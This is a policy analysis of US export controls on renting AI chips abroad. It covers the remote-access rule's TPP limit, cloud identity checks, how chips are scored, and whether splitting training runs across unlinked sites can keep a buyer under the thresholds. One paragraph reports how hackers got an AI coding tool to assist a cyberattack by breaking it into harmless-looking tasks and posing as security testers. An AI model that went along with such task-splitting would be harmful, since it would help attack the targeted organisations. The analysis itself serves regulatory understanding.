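A foreign cloud with a Chinese parent faces much tighter limits on buying chips. If Alibaba's subsidiary in Japan wanted to buy a single H100, the supplier would need a licence under the 2023 control, and BIS would presumably refuse it. But a Japanese-owned data centre could buy thousands of H100s and rent 757 of them to the same subsidiary without a licence, as long as no other restricted-country company used the site and Alibaba used no more than half of it.

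Chinese-made chips are the obvious candidates for the last row of the table, although being made in China doesn't by itself put a chip outside US jurisdiction. A foreign cloud can also fall outside the remote-access rule by using American chips that are too slow to be on the control list. The new licence requirement covers only listed chips, though the slower ones remain subject to other export rules.

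### What Chinese companies have rented abroad

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on sales to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The article attributes much of the rise to data centres built to serve Chinese customers, and says some of it was probably due to chips that buyers sent on to China. Import figures don't distinguish between the two, and rental contracts seldom become public.

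The 2024 US proposal would not have covered Nscale's rental of 2,304 B200 chips in Norway to Spring, ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore. Nscale is a British company with its own machines in Norway, so it is neither a US person nor a reseller of American capacity.

The rental seems to have been lawful. BIS advised in January 2009 that selling computing capacity falls outside the export regulations, and it reaffirmed that advice in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also took the view that letting a foreigner use a program on an American server was not an export if the foreigner could not download it.

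Under BIS's new reading of the 2023 control, the supplier would have needed a licence to deliver the chips to Norway if it knew that Spring would use more than half of the data centre's computing power. Spring provided about 73 per cent of Nscale's revenue in 2025, but that figure covers the whole company and doesn't show how much of the data centre Spring was using. The shipment may have been unlawful even if the rental was lawful, but only under an interpretation that BIS spelled out three years after the control took effect.

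The remote-access rule clearly changes the position, because Spring's chips add up to 82.9 million TPP, nearly seven times the limit. If the contract is still running, Nscale would need a licence by 17 February 2027 or would have to cut Spring to 333 chips, or fewer if other restricted-country companies use the same site. The exclusion for recommender systems, which suits ByteDance unusually well, could apply if Spring uses the chips only to decide which videos TikTok shows to whom.

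Shenzhen University's rental of AWS servers through Yunda Technology was tiny by comparison, and the evidence for it is weaker. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, the 200,000 yuan it spent would have paid for roughly one advanced chip for a year. The rental was probably lawful too, since BIS's advice about computing services did not depend on the customer's country. The remote-access rule would not normally affect a rental of this size, even if the servers were abroad.

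In a third case, the need for a licence depends on whether the company rented its chips or bought them. In October 2026, a report linked 32 export-restricted B300 chips to China Telecom through an exposed monitoring tool, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026). The article mentions this alongside smuggling and does not describe a rental contract. The chips have a combined TPP of 1.7 million, about a seventh of the limit, so China Telecom could probably have rented them in a large foreign data centre without anyone needing a licence. A supplier would have needed a licence to ship even one of them to China Telecom.

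### What other governments require

A foreign data centre might face customer checks under its own country's law, whatever the United States does, but there is little sign of such checks so far.

Malaysia has gone furthest of the Southeast Asian countries where Chinese companies rent chips, but its plan concerns hardware. In November 2026 its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, as The Vanguard USA (2026) reported. The report does not give a start date or mention a duty to identify customers.

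The Malaysian government could use these two figures to notice missing chips. A data centre that had imported 10,000 H100s would need about 12.5 megawatts to run them all, before cooling. If it drew only 4 megawatts for months, most of the chips would be idle or somewhere else. But the figures would be the same whether the data centre rented all 10,000 chips to a company in Shanghai or to Malaysian banks.

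Singapore does not appear to require data centres to trace who owns their customers, though such a duty would be especially useful there because many of the intermediate companies in these arrangements are based in the country. For now, the American licence is the stricter requirement on advanced chips in Singapore.

Gulf data centres, too, may have gone through a good deal of American vetting, but that does not establish that their own governments make them vet customers. Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain were on the list of countries for which the United States required a licence under the October 2023 rules, and BIS has now gone back to that list. A&O Shearman reports that BIS presumes it will approve applications for this group, apart from those involving Macau or countries under an arms embargo. For the United Arab Emirates, the licence requirement depends on a separate July 2026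 rule that gave the country more favourable treatment, and Holland & Knight notes an exception for deals in which every party has American approval in advance.

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers of large models, which doesn't include companies that only rent out machines. European and British clouds must obey their own governments' sanctions, so they need some way to recognise customers on a sanctions list. Neither the EU nor Britain seems to have a general rule requiring compute providers to trace their customers' owners or report large training runs. Nscale investigated ByteDance, but the known reasons were commercial, including the conditions of its loan.

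BIS is trying to change other governments' behaviour through the remote-access rule. It says it will monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, a lower status in the export control system, and action against the companies involved. Legal 500 says that when BIS decides on licences for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, it will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well that country cooperates on enforcement. Malaysia's disclosure plan could therefore help its data centres get chips, whether or not that was its purpose.

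BIS did not explain in its summary what would count as tolerating evasion. A government that doesn't collect customer information may not know that a data centre has broken an American rule. If BIS treats that ignorance as tolerance, it will be asking other countries to adopt customer screening without having proposed a common standard.

### Would strict American duties send customers elsewhere?

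Some customers may move to foreign clouds if American ones have to ask more questions. In their comment on the 2024 proposal, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) pointed out that BIS had no jurisdiction over non-US providers. They warned that a reporting duty on American clouds alone could lead AI developers, "both good and bad actors", to use foreign ones. The government would then learn less about large training runs, and American companies would lose the business.

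They recommended that BIS go ahead with the customer identification rules but hold back the AI training reports until it had persuaded allies to adopt complementary rules. They also wanted BIS to explain more clearly what danger the reports were meant to address, and to set a computing threshold it could adjust over time.

There is a reasonable case for treating the two duties differently, even though customers could move abroad to avoid either one. Feldgoise and Dohmen accepted that identity checks by American providers alone would not stop malicious actors from using clouds elsewhere. But if a hacker leaves an American cloud because it requires identification, that cloud has at least become harder to misuse. Training reports have no such local benefit, because they are useful only if the government receives them, and a developer who leaves takes the information along.

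The report would also have given some honest customers a stronger reason to leave. A French company might not mind showing an American cloud provider its registration papers, but could object to the provider telling the US government when the company planned to train its next model and how it would protect that model.

Nobody has been able to measure how many customers the proposal would push abroad, because it never took effect. The closest evidence is the growth of data centres in Southeast Asia. Chinese companies that could not buy chips at home rented them in neighbouring countries, so customers will cross borders when a rule applies on only one side. But those companies were escaping a ban, which is a much stronger reason to move than a report that would have let the customer keep renting.

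The size of the project also matters. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 14,300 B200 chips for 90 days. Nscale's 2,304 chips would need about a year and a half. A foreign developer planning such a run would have had few providers to choose from in 2024, when the three American hyperscalers had more than 60 per cent of the cloud market. It has more choice now that neoclouds such as Nscale and Nebius are building large sites. But chips are still scarce, and a developer would be unlikely to give up a cluster of that size just to avoid identity checks.

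Displacement is more plausible for smaller customers, who can move more easily. The AI training report would not have affected them, but they would have faced the identity checks. CSET's advice supported those checks and may have underestimated the displacement they could cause.

### Control through the supply of chips

The remote-access rule avoids part of the problem CSET raised. In 2024 BIS could not order a Norwegian cloud to identify its customers, but it did have jurisdiction over the cloud's Nvidia chips. It now uses that jurisdiction to regulate the cloud's services. A Chinese company that switches foreign clouds will face the same limit wherever the chips are controlled, so a data centre in Norway gains no advantage over one in Japan by asking customers fewer questions.

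The rule binds foreign operators mainly because they need more chips. BIS can't easily send inspectors into a Norwegian data centre, but it can punish the chip supplier, and the supplier can refuse to deliver. Legal 500 calls customer screening by foreign data centres "effectively mandatory" for this reason. An operator that ignores the rule also risks being put on the Entity List or temporarily banned from receiving American exports. These threats matter less to an operator that has all the hardware it wants and plans to run it until it wears out.

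Nvidia may have started imposing its own condition on data centre operators before BIS published the rule. On 3 November 2026, the Financial Times, citing five people familiar with the matter, reported that the company had told operators to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to customers outside China. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* relays that the condition dates from the summer, applies worldwide and covers only future contracts, and that Nvidia's sales staff passed it on orally.

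This limit probably exists. The articles that repeat the story all rely on the Financial Times, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it to the news agency AFP, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*. CNBC later described a similar limit, but it is unclear whether it had confirmed the story independently. The accounts also differ on what the operator has to count. The Vanguard USA refers to services, TechRadar to revenue, and CNBC to GPUs. An operator that charged Chinese customers higher prices could meet the limit when measured by GPUs but not when measured by revenue.

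On any of these measures, Nvidia's limit is looser than the remote-access rule for a large operator. A company with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 to Chinese customers and still meet Nvidia's condition, but those chips would total 77.6 million TPP, far above BIS's limit if they were all in one data centre. Nvidia's condition can be stricter for a small operator. A company with 100 H100s could lose its supply for renting 60 of them to several Chinese customers, even though the combined TPP of those 60 chips would be less than a tenth of BIS's limit.

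Some operators reportedly depend heavily on Chinese demand. A Singapore cloud provider told the Financial Times that it had become difficult to find enough international customers outside America, and that strict enforcement would "definitely hurt business", according to TechRadar. Nvidia has cut the number of Asian companies allowed to buy its AI chips by more than half this year. A data centre operator that has lost this permission has less reason to refuse Chinese customers for the chips it already owns, because it has no future supply to protect.

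Controlling the chips also creates displacement problems. The remote-access rule doesn't cover chips in the United States, so a Chinese company that loses its cluster in Norway could try to rent one in Virginia. This is the reverse of the displacement CSET feared, because the stricter duty now applies abroad. Chip sellers' warnings to neoclouds may prevent some of these moves.

Over time, foreign clouds could switch to chips that the United States does not control. In its statement on the reported limit, Nvidia warned that if the world's clouds rely on foreign-made chips, foreign companies will build the models and applications too. Nvidia gains from selling more chips, so this claim should be treated with caution. Judging by prices in China, the switch does not yet seem easy. TechRadar reports that what it calls a complete rack of B300s, probably a single server at that price, sells for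 about $600,000 internationally but sold for about $2.8 million in China in October 2026. Buyers would be unlikely to pay more than four times the international price if they had a good substitute.

The rule also does not require training reports, so CSET's original concern about them remains. BIS could try to attach a reporting duty to the chips as well, but it would then collect information about allied companies through a law meant to keep technology from adversaries. Allied governments would probably be more willing to accept reports to their own regulators, which is close to what Feldgoise and Dohmen recommended.

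## Do the rules reach inference providers and chips not made by Nvidia?

The 2024 proposal would have covered companies that rent out machines, but mostly not those that sell only a trained model's output. The remote-access rule is less clear about model output because BIS did not define "access". The make of the chip matters much less, since neither measure's definitions mention Nvidia, and fast chips from AMD, Google or Amazon count towards the 12,000,000 TPP limit just as Nvidia's do. Huawei's chips are an exception, because BIS has warned that merely using them may break American law.

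### Which model services count as IaaS?

Under the 2024 proposal, a service was IaaS only if the customer could run "software that is not predefined" on it. Many commenters had urged the Department of Commerce to interpret "provider" as broadly as possible to catch more hackers. Others wanted it to exempt companies that sold finished software or development platforms but no infrastructure. The table applies the department's wording to four products.

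| Product | What the customer supplies | IaaS under the 2024 proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| Chat interface to a fixed model | Questions and files | No, unless the customer can also run code |
| Hosted open-weight model | Requests | No |
| Fine-tuning service | Training examples, sometimes with detailed instructions | Unclear |
| Dedicated machine running the customer's own model | The model and the software that runs it | Yes |

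A question typed into a chat product changes what the model writes, but the provider chooses the program that processes it. However, many chat products can also write a program and run it on a small isolated computer, and some let customers upload their own code. Under a literal reading of the definition, a subscription to such a product is IaaS, and an American provider would have had to verify its foreign subscribers. That would be an odd result for a tool that may not use an AI chip, but the definition had no minimum size.

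Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A customer of a hosted version could therefore run the same model elsewhere, but the provider decides what runs on the hosted service. A service that lets customers upload their own modified version is harder to classify. Parameters are probably data rather than software, because they are numbers that the provider's program reads, but replacing them can change the service as much as installing a new program.

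Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on the customer's examples. If the provider's own program does all the training, the customer supplies no software. Tinker, which the start-up Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, gives customers more control. They write the training procedure on their own computers and send each step to the company's cluster. Their code never runs on the cluster, so Tinker might not be IaaS either, even though customers use it to train models on someone else's chips.

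The department seems to have wanted reports on such work. In one of its examples, a US company that trains a model for a foreign client has to report the training, although the client runs nothing itself. But the reporting duty applied only to IaaS providers, so the company would have to report only if it also sold something that counts as IaaS. A hyperscaler might therefore have had to report a large fine-tuning job that a specialist inference provider could have left unreported.

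A dedicated machine is plainly IaaS if the customer installs the software. Some inference providers instead reserve chips for one customer and load the customer's model, but keep control of the server. The definition of IaaS included managed services, so the department would have had a good case for covering this arrangement too.

### Does model output count as access to computing power?

The remote-access rule depends on whether a data centre gives restricted-country companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP, not on the IaaS test. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not define "remote access", and takes it to mean using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity. A company that buys answers from a model does not fit this description well.

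BIS's older advice was that using a program on an American server without downloading it was not an export. That also favours excluding model output, because a model interface works in much the same way. The law firm Wiley thinks the new rule materially narrows BIS's earlier position without entirely overturning it. American export guidance for supercomputers once made a similar distinction, calling for more security paperwork for remote users with full computational access than for those who could run only certain programs.

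On the other hand, the rule covers computing power supplied "to or for" a restricted-country company, including indirect access through an intermediary, as the National Law Review notes. Every answer from a model takes some computation on the customer's behalf. If model output never counted as computing power, a Chinese company could replace a rented cluster with requests that use just as much of it.

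BIS would then have to decide how to count a customer's computing power, because inference providers usually spread many customers' requests over a shared pool of chips. Suppose a pool of 10,000 H100s in Japan serves a Shanghai company that accounts for 2 per cent of the work. The company's share is equivalent to 200 chips, or 3.2 million TPP, but any of the 10,000 chips might handle its requests, and together they come to 158 million TPP. The share seems the more sensible measure, and on that basis the company would cross the limit at about 7.6 per cent of the pool. A chip supplier would find it hard to predict such a share before shipping the chips.

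BIS's preamble could also reach model services. In the passage Holland & Knight quotes, it applies the licence requirement where a data centre's customer is itself "providing SI models" to a restricted-country company. Suppose a Singapore inference provider rents 1,000 H100s in Japan, runs an open-weight model on them and sells answers to a retailer in Shanghai. It is unclear whether this counts as "providing" a model. The retailer never receives the model, so it has arguably bought a service, but people in the industry also use "providing" to mean giving access through an interface. Jones Day describes the requirement as covering remote access used to "train or supply models", which fits a finished model slightly better. It is also unclear whether all 1,000 chips would count if the retailer were one of 500 customers.

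Fine-tuning is easier to classify. If the Singapore company trains a model for the retailer, it is doing what the preamble describes, regardless of who wrote the software. The rules still apply only if the chips exceed the limit, and many fine-tuning jobs need only a few chips.

A finished model is easier to export than the computing power used to train it. The AI Diffusion Rule had added the parameters of the most advanced closed models to the control list, but BIS has removed that entry, according to Holland & Knight. A US company could train a model in Texas and send it to a customer in Shanghai without a licence under that entry, although sanctions and limits on military uses would still apply. If it trained the same model for the same customer on 758 H100s in Norway, the remote-access rule would apply.

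An inference provider would struggle to use the exclusion for recommender systems. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) interprets the exclusion as not covering any system that incorporates a generative model. An online shop might lose the exclusion if it used a language model to explain its recommendations.

### How chips from other makers score

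The 2024 proposal covered rented machines regardless of which chips they contained, and would have required information about the chip only in the AI training report. The remote-access rule identifies chips by their entries on the US control list, which classifies them mainly by performance.

According to the National Law Review, the speed used to calculate a chip's TPP is twice its peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Manufacturers normally include this doubling in the speed they advertise, so TPP is usually the advertised figure multiplied by the bit length. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts.

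The National Law Review calculated the score for AMD's MI325X. The other scores below are calculated from the manufacturers' published peak speeds, in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | Peak speed | Bit length | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 8 | 20,919 | 574 |
| Google Ironwood | 4,614 | 8 | 36,912 | 326 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2,520 | 8 | 20,160 | 596 |
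| Cerebras WSE-3, as advertised | 125,000 | 16 | 2,000,000 | 7 |
| Groq, first generation | 750 | 8 | 6,000 | 2,001 |

The figure for Cerebras is the least certain because the advertised speed of its WSE-3 chip may include gains from skipping zeros, which TPP excludes. If the chip's speed without those gains were an eighth of the advertised figure, its score would be 250,000 and a data centre could rent out 48 of them, instead of six, without exceeding the limit.

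Bit length can also change a chip's score substantially. AMD advertises about 10,066 trillion operations per second for its newer MI355X with either 4-bit or 6-bit numbers. The 4-bit speed gives a score of about 40,300, but the 6-bit speed gives about 60,400, so exceeding the limit would take 199 chips instead of 299. Groq's chip would score about 3,000 on 16-bit numbers, below the main control threshold of 4,800, but its 8-bit score is above it.

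TPP is a poor measure of how well a chip runs models. A model writes an answer one token (a short piece of text) at a time, and fetching data from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with a TPP of about 2,370, just low enough to stay off the control list, but its memory delivers 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. The US government separately restricted H20 sales to China in April 2025, but the new limit counts only listed chips. A foreign data centre could apparently rent thousands of H20s to Chinese companies without adding to its aggregate TPP, but 326 Google chips would put it over the limit.

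Google and Amazon mostly use their chips in their own data centres. If Google ships Ironwood chips to a site in Finland, the exporter and the operator belong to the same group, so no outside supplier asks for customer records. Google would still need a licence to give restricted-country companies more computing power than the limit allows, but only its own staff would be checking whether they had passed it.

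The designer's identity can also matter for chips from smaller companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips belonged on the control list unless they came from an approved or authorised designer or met other tests. The remote-access rule leaves factories fewer ways to overcome this presumption. Holland & Knight warns that designers in Israel, for example, cannot become "authorized", so factories will need a licence to deliver their chips unless the bureau has already approved the designer.

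### What changes for Huawei chips?

Huawei's main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, is fast enough to belong on the control list. Huawei's engineers report that it performs 752 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 12,032, about three quarters of an H100's. It would take 998 of these chips to exceed the limit, or three of Huawei's CloudMatrix systems, which have 384 chips each.

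The chips must also come under US jurisdiction. In guidance of 13 May 2025, BIS claimed that they probably do. It named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and reasoned that their makers had probably used American software or equipment without the necessary licence. If so, the chips fall under General Prohibition 10, which forbids people to buy, sell, finance, store or use an item if they know that an export violation has occurred or will occur in connection with it. BIS made an exception for companies that obtain a chip only to test it.

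BIS first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, then changed this to a warning about the risk. The softer wording is easier to defend because whether using a chip violates the controls depends on how that chip was made. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that anyone who helped carry out the US measure could be breaking Chinese law.

The law may therefore be stricter for Huawei chips than for Nvidia's. A Malaysian data centre can rent 500 H100s to a Chinese company without crossing the new limit, but it could violate US rules by using 500 Ascend 910Cs, even if all its customers were Malaysian banks.

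In practice, BIS has much less control over who rents Huawei chips, because it relies on suppliers to enforce customer checks. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019 and has little reason to ask a data centre for customer records on BIS's behalf. An operator that also wants Nvidia chips could lose access to them by installing Huawei's, but a Chinese cloud that uses only Huawei chips has already lost access to most of what BIS could cut off.

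For now, a shortage of Chinese chips limits this gap. *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) quotes the consultant Paul Triolo, who says Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia. Chinese chipmakers have not kept up with demand, though Triolo thinks this could change from 2027. Some Chinese AI companies already combine domestic chips with older Nvidia ones. This is easier for inference than for training, because separate groups of chips can answer separate requests.

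### Why a training threshold misses inference

The reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP in the October 2023 order applied to training, so a foreign customer could have rented any number of machines to run finished models without triggering a report. Under the 2024 proposal, the provider would still have had to identify that customer, but the government would not have learned how much computing power the customer used.

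On one day in early 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek ran its V3 and R1 models on an average of about 1,800 Nvidia H800 chips, according to its published figures. The models processed roughly 434 billion tokens that day, excluding repeated input for which DeepSeek reused stored results. A model needs about two operations per token for each parameter it uses, and these models use 37 billion parameters per token, so the day's total was about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP. At that rate, reaching 10^26 FLOP would take more than eight years, even if inference counted toward the threshold.

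The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so DeepSeek's chips had an aggregate TPP of almost 29 million. If DeepSeek had rented them in a foreign data centre, their total would have been more than double the remote-access limit. That limit applies whether the customer is training a model or running one. This fits the purpose of the US chip controls, which Morrison Foerster describes as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can get to develop and deploy frontier AI models.

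A training threshold is also a weaker guide to a model's abilities than it used to be, because developers now gain more from work done after pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. In 2025, DeepSeek described making an experimental model, R1-Zero, by training V3 further through trial and error. This raised the score on an American school mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Using the model's most common answer from 64 attempts at each question raised the score to 86.7 per cent without any more training.

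This additional training took about 101,000 chip-hours, compared with almost 2.8 million for V3. Even if the chips had run at peak speed throughout, they would have performed about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a 250th of the threshold. A regulator could also count the computing power used to train the base model, but a cloud provider might not know how much that was, or even which model the customer had started from.

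A program can check the answers to mathematics problems, so other abilities may not improve as easily. But the broader trend is similar. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 also links recent progress to better methods after pre-training and to models using more computing power to answer.

Some post-training is now large enough to exceed a compute threshold. xAI said in July 2025 that it had trained Grok 4 through trial and error on a scale comparable to pre-training. Much of the computation in such a run goes to generating attempts for another program to grade, so a provider that sees only how busy the chips are could mistake the training for inference.

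A training threshold still has some use, because post-training works best on a strong base model, which someone has to train first. But the customer doing the post-training or inference may not have trained the base model, since anyone can download an open-weight model.

### What inference providers can see

Inference providers may need less outside reporting because they can read and log their customers' requests. They can look for signs of a cyberattack, refuse to answer and close the account. A company renting out bare machines cannot easily tell whether a model is writing advertisements or planning an attack.

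In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations. The hackers had divided the attack into harmless-looking tasks and claimed to be testing security. They broke into a few of their targets before Anthropic stopped them and banned their accounts. So monitoring can expose an attack that a company renting out machines would probably miss, but sometimes only after the hackers have broken in.

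Some inference providers also check identities without a general legal duty. In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations for a government identity document before they could use some of its advanced models through its developer interface. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned by businesses from China or other places it does not serve. That policy would exclude the widely held Chinese company's Delaware subsidiary, which the 2024 proposal could have treated as an American customer.

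These checks vary by company, and some providers promise business customers not to store their requests. Resellers can also hide the user's identity. When Sichuan University planned to buy access to OpenAI's models through an intermediary, Microsoft might have been able to examine the requests while knowing only the intermediary's name. A customer who wants to avoid monitoring altogether can rent a machine and run an open-weight model on it. Only the company that owns the machine could then question the customer.

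## Can a buyer stay below the thresholds by spreading work across providers?

A buyer could probably have avoided the training report in the 2024 proposal by dividing a large run among several American cloud providers, because each would have seen only its own part. The buyer would still have faced an identity check for each account, because those checks had no minimum size. Under the remote-access rule, a restricted-country company can use up to the limit at each of several foreign data centres, provided the centres are not linked. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take dozens of such sites, and coordinating them would be expensive.

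### What each rule adds up

| Measure | What counts | Who has to count it | Over what period | Does use at other providers count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks, 2024 proposal | Every foreign account, however small | Each US provider | From the opening of the account | Not relevant |
| AI training report, 2024 proposal | The size of the model's training | Each US provider, if it knows | The whole run | Yes, but the provider may not know of it |
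| Remote-access limit, 2026 | The speed of the chips available to restricted-country companies | The chip supplier and the data centre operator | None; it applies at any moment | Only at linked sites |
| 50 per cent test, older control | A company's share of a data centre's computing power | The chip supplier | Not stated | No |

The duty to report a training run depended on the model, not the customer's account. The Department of Commerce defined a training run as any process by which a model "learns from data" using computing power, and did not require the run to take place at a single provider or site. A provider that supplied a tenth of a run would therefore still have had to report it if the provider knew that the whole run met the technical conditions. But the provider's own records would not have shown whether it did. The department suggested that the conditions might include the total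 computing power used to pre-train the model, which only the customer would know.

Moving a half-trained model to another provider would not have restarted the count under the 2024 proposal, because computation was totalled per model. The remote-access limit does not add up use over time, so a company can use 700 H100s at one site indefinitely.

The identity checks would have left a record with each provider, but nobody would have combined the records. An investigator who already suspected a company could have asked all ten providers about it. The yearly certifications would not have revealed that the same company was renting from all ten, because they gave numbers of customers but not their names.

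### The single-site test in the 2023 order

The department never published its technical conditions, so the interim test in section 4.2(c) of the October 2023 order, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), applied. It covered a model that required more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster with "a set of machines physically co-located in a single datacenter". Those machines had to be connected at over 100 gigabits per second and have a combined theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

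A run had to meet all of these conditions. If a developer had used 10^26 operations at ten sites, none of them fast enough to qualify alone, the test would not have covered the model. A developer with one very large site could not have avoided the test by adding several small ones, because its cluster would still have had a qualifying set of machines in one building.

The speed condition excluded even some runs at a single site. The order did not specify how many bits each number should have when measuring speed, or whether to include the gain from skipping zeros (sparsity). Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers, 50,500 with 8-bit numbers, and 25,300 with 8-bit numbers and sparsity. The 32,500 H100s that could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would have met the condition only if their speed was measured with 8-bit numbers and sparsity.

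A cluster with a maximum speed just below 10^20 operations per second could complete 10^26 operations in about 29 days at 40 per cent of that speed. A customer could therefore have trained a model well above the first threshold with one provider, in one building, without meeting the test.

The cluster's speed and network were practical criteria to include, because a provider knows both from its own equipment, whereas it has to infer the number of operations in a customer's run. The single-site condition is harder to defend, because developers were already training across sites. In December 2023, about five weeks after the order, Google reported that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model on chips in multiple data centres.

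Section 4.2(b) of the order offered a simpler alternative by requiring developers themselves to report. Its interim threshold for most models was 10^26 operations, wherever the training took place. In September 2024, BIS proposed detailed rules for those reports that also changed the definition of a large cluster. The proposed definition excluded sparsity, raised the connection speed to 300 gigabits per second and no longer required the machines to be in a single data centre. But the proposal applied to developers and owners of clusters, and it did not amend the rule for cloud providers.

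### One training run under both thresholds

A developer that wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days needs 32,500 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed. Renting them would cost about $210 million at an assumed $3 per chip per hour. If the developer divides the run equally among ten providers, each supplies 10^25 FLOP from about 3,250 chips.

None of the ten providers could have worked out from its billing records that the run was reportable. Even at full speed, 3,250 H100s perform only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, a quarter of the threshold. A provider would have had to learn about the rest from the customer, or from evidence it could miss only by deliberately ignoring it. During negotiations, the customer might well have had to explain why it wanted 3,250 chips and a fast connection to nine other clouds.

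Splitting the run the same way does not keep a restricted-country company below the remote-access rule's limit if the chips are abroad. Each share has an aggregate TPP of about 51.5 million, more than four times the limit. To stay below it, the company could use no more than 757 H100s at each site. Each site would then supply about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, so the run would need 43 unlinked sites.

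Because the rule limits speed rather than total use, the developer could use fewer sites by taking longer. It could also train with 8-bit numbers, which double the H100's speed without changing its TPP. The table's figures are based on 757 H100s per site running at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| Length of the run | Sites needed with 16-bit numbers | Sites needed with 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 43 | 22 |
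| 180 days | 22 | 11 |
| One year | 11 | 6 |

Newer chips barely change these figures. A site could offer only 333 of Nvidia's B200s, but they would do about as much work as 757 H100s. A developer also can't extend a run indefinitely. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power in AI, estimated in 2022 that runs longer than about 15 months make little sense, because runs started later with better chips and methods will overtake them.

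Fewer sites would be suitable than the limit alone implies. Each of the 43 sites would need at least 1,514 H100s, or about 65,000 in all, to stay within the older control's 50 per cent test as well. If the limit applies to all restricted-country customers together, which is unsettled, the sites also couldn't serve any other such customers.

A Chinese developer renting in the United States would have no limit to stay under, and splitting the run across many neoclouds would not ease the pressure chip sellers put on those providers to drop Chinese customers.

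### Can a customer's own job link two sites?

All of this assumes that the sites are unlinked. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes linked data centres as facilities whose physical or digital networks let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Morrison Foerster also joins the three activities with "and", but Katten uses "or". The difference matters for training across sites, where each site normally has a copy of the model but work doesn't move between them. Such sites replicate data but may not balance workloads or share a pool of chips, so they might count as linked only under Katten's wording.

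An operator with several sites can link them without any customer asking. Legal 500 notes that workloads may move between connected facilities. If an operator's software sends each new job to whichever site has free chips, the sites probably count as linked, and the operator then has to add up the computing power its restricted-country customers can use at all of them. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites assess whether to separate those customers' computing power from everyone else's.

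The outcome is much less clear when the customer connects the sites. Suppose a Shanghai company rents 700 H100s from an operator in Norway and 700 from an unrelated operator in Japan, then uses its own software to train one model across both sites. The operators have no contract or private line between them, and their machines communicate over the internet. The combined total is 22.2 million TPP, but neither site exceeds 12 million.

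On a narrow reading, these sites are not linked, because the definition concerns what the facilities' own networks enable them to do. This reading fits Holland & Knight's description of linked sites as "a single pooled resource", since the Norwegian operator does not offer anyone a pool that includes chips in Japan.

On a broad reading they are, because BIS expressly included digital links. The National Law Review summarises the test as whether the sites share computing resources or workloads, and one training job running at two sites is a shared workload in the ordinary sense. The broad reading also fits the purpose BIS gave in its press release, which was to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to circumvent existing restrictions.

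The narrow reading is easier to apply. If an internet connection were enough to link data centres, nearly all of them would be linked. If the test were instead the customer's software, each operator's duties would depend on what its customer does in another company's building. Even then, the operator would usually not be liable, because the rule requires knowledge. But an operator whose customer had told it about the Japanese half of the job would take a considerable risk by relying on the narrow reading.

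BIS could resolve this after the comment period. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the method of adding up sites key issues that companies should consider commenting on. BIS could exclude connections made only by customers, which would make the limit predictable but easier to avoid. Or it could count those connections whenever an operator knows of them, and specify how much an operator has to ask about them.

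### Why training needs fast links

Developers speed up training by running several copies of a model, each on different text. At each step, every copy computes how its parameters should change. The copies then average these changes so that they all start the next step with the same parameters, which requires exchanging a very large amount of data.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on up to 16,384 H100s, using about 16 million tokens in each step for much of the training. At the speed Meta reported, a step would take about six seconds. At two bytes per parameter, one full set of changes to the parameters comes to 810 gigabytes, and sending it over a single 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 65 seconds. Two sites that shared the training and exchanged changes over one such connection after every step would be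 idle more than nine tenths of the time.

Inside a data centre this is manageable because thousands of chips each have fast connections and can exchange their portions at the same time. Large models need even faster links within each group of servers, because no single chip can hold the whole model. Developers that train across sites therefore usually keep complete copies of the model at each site and exchange only the changes over the long-distance connection.

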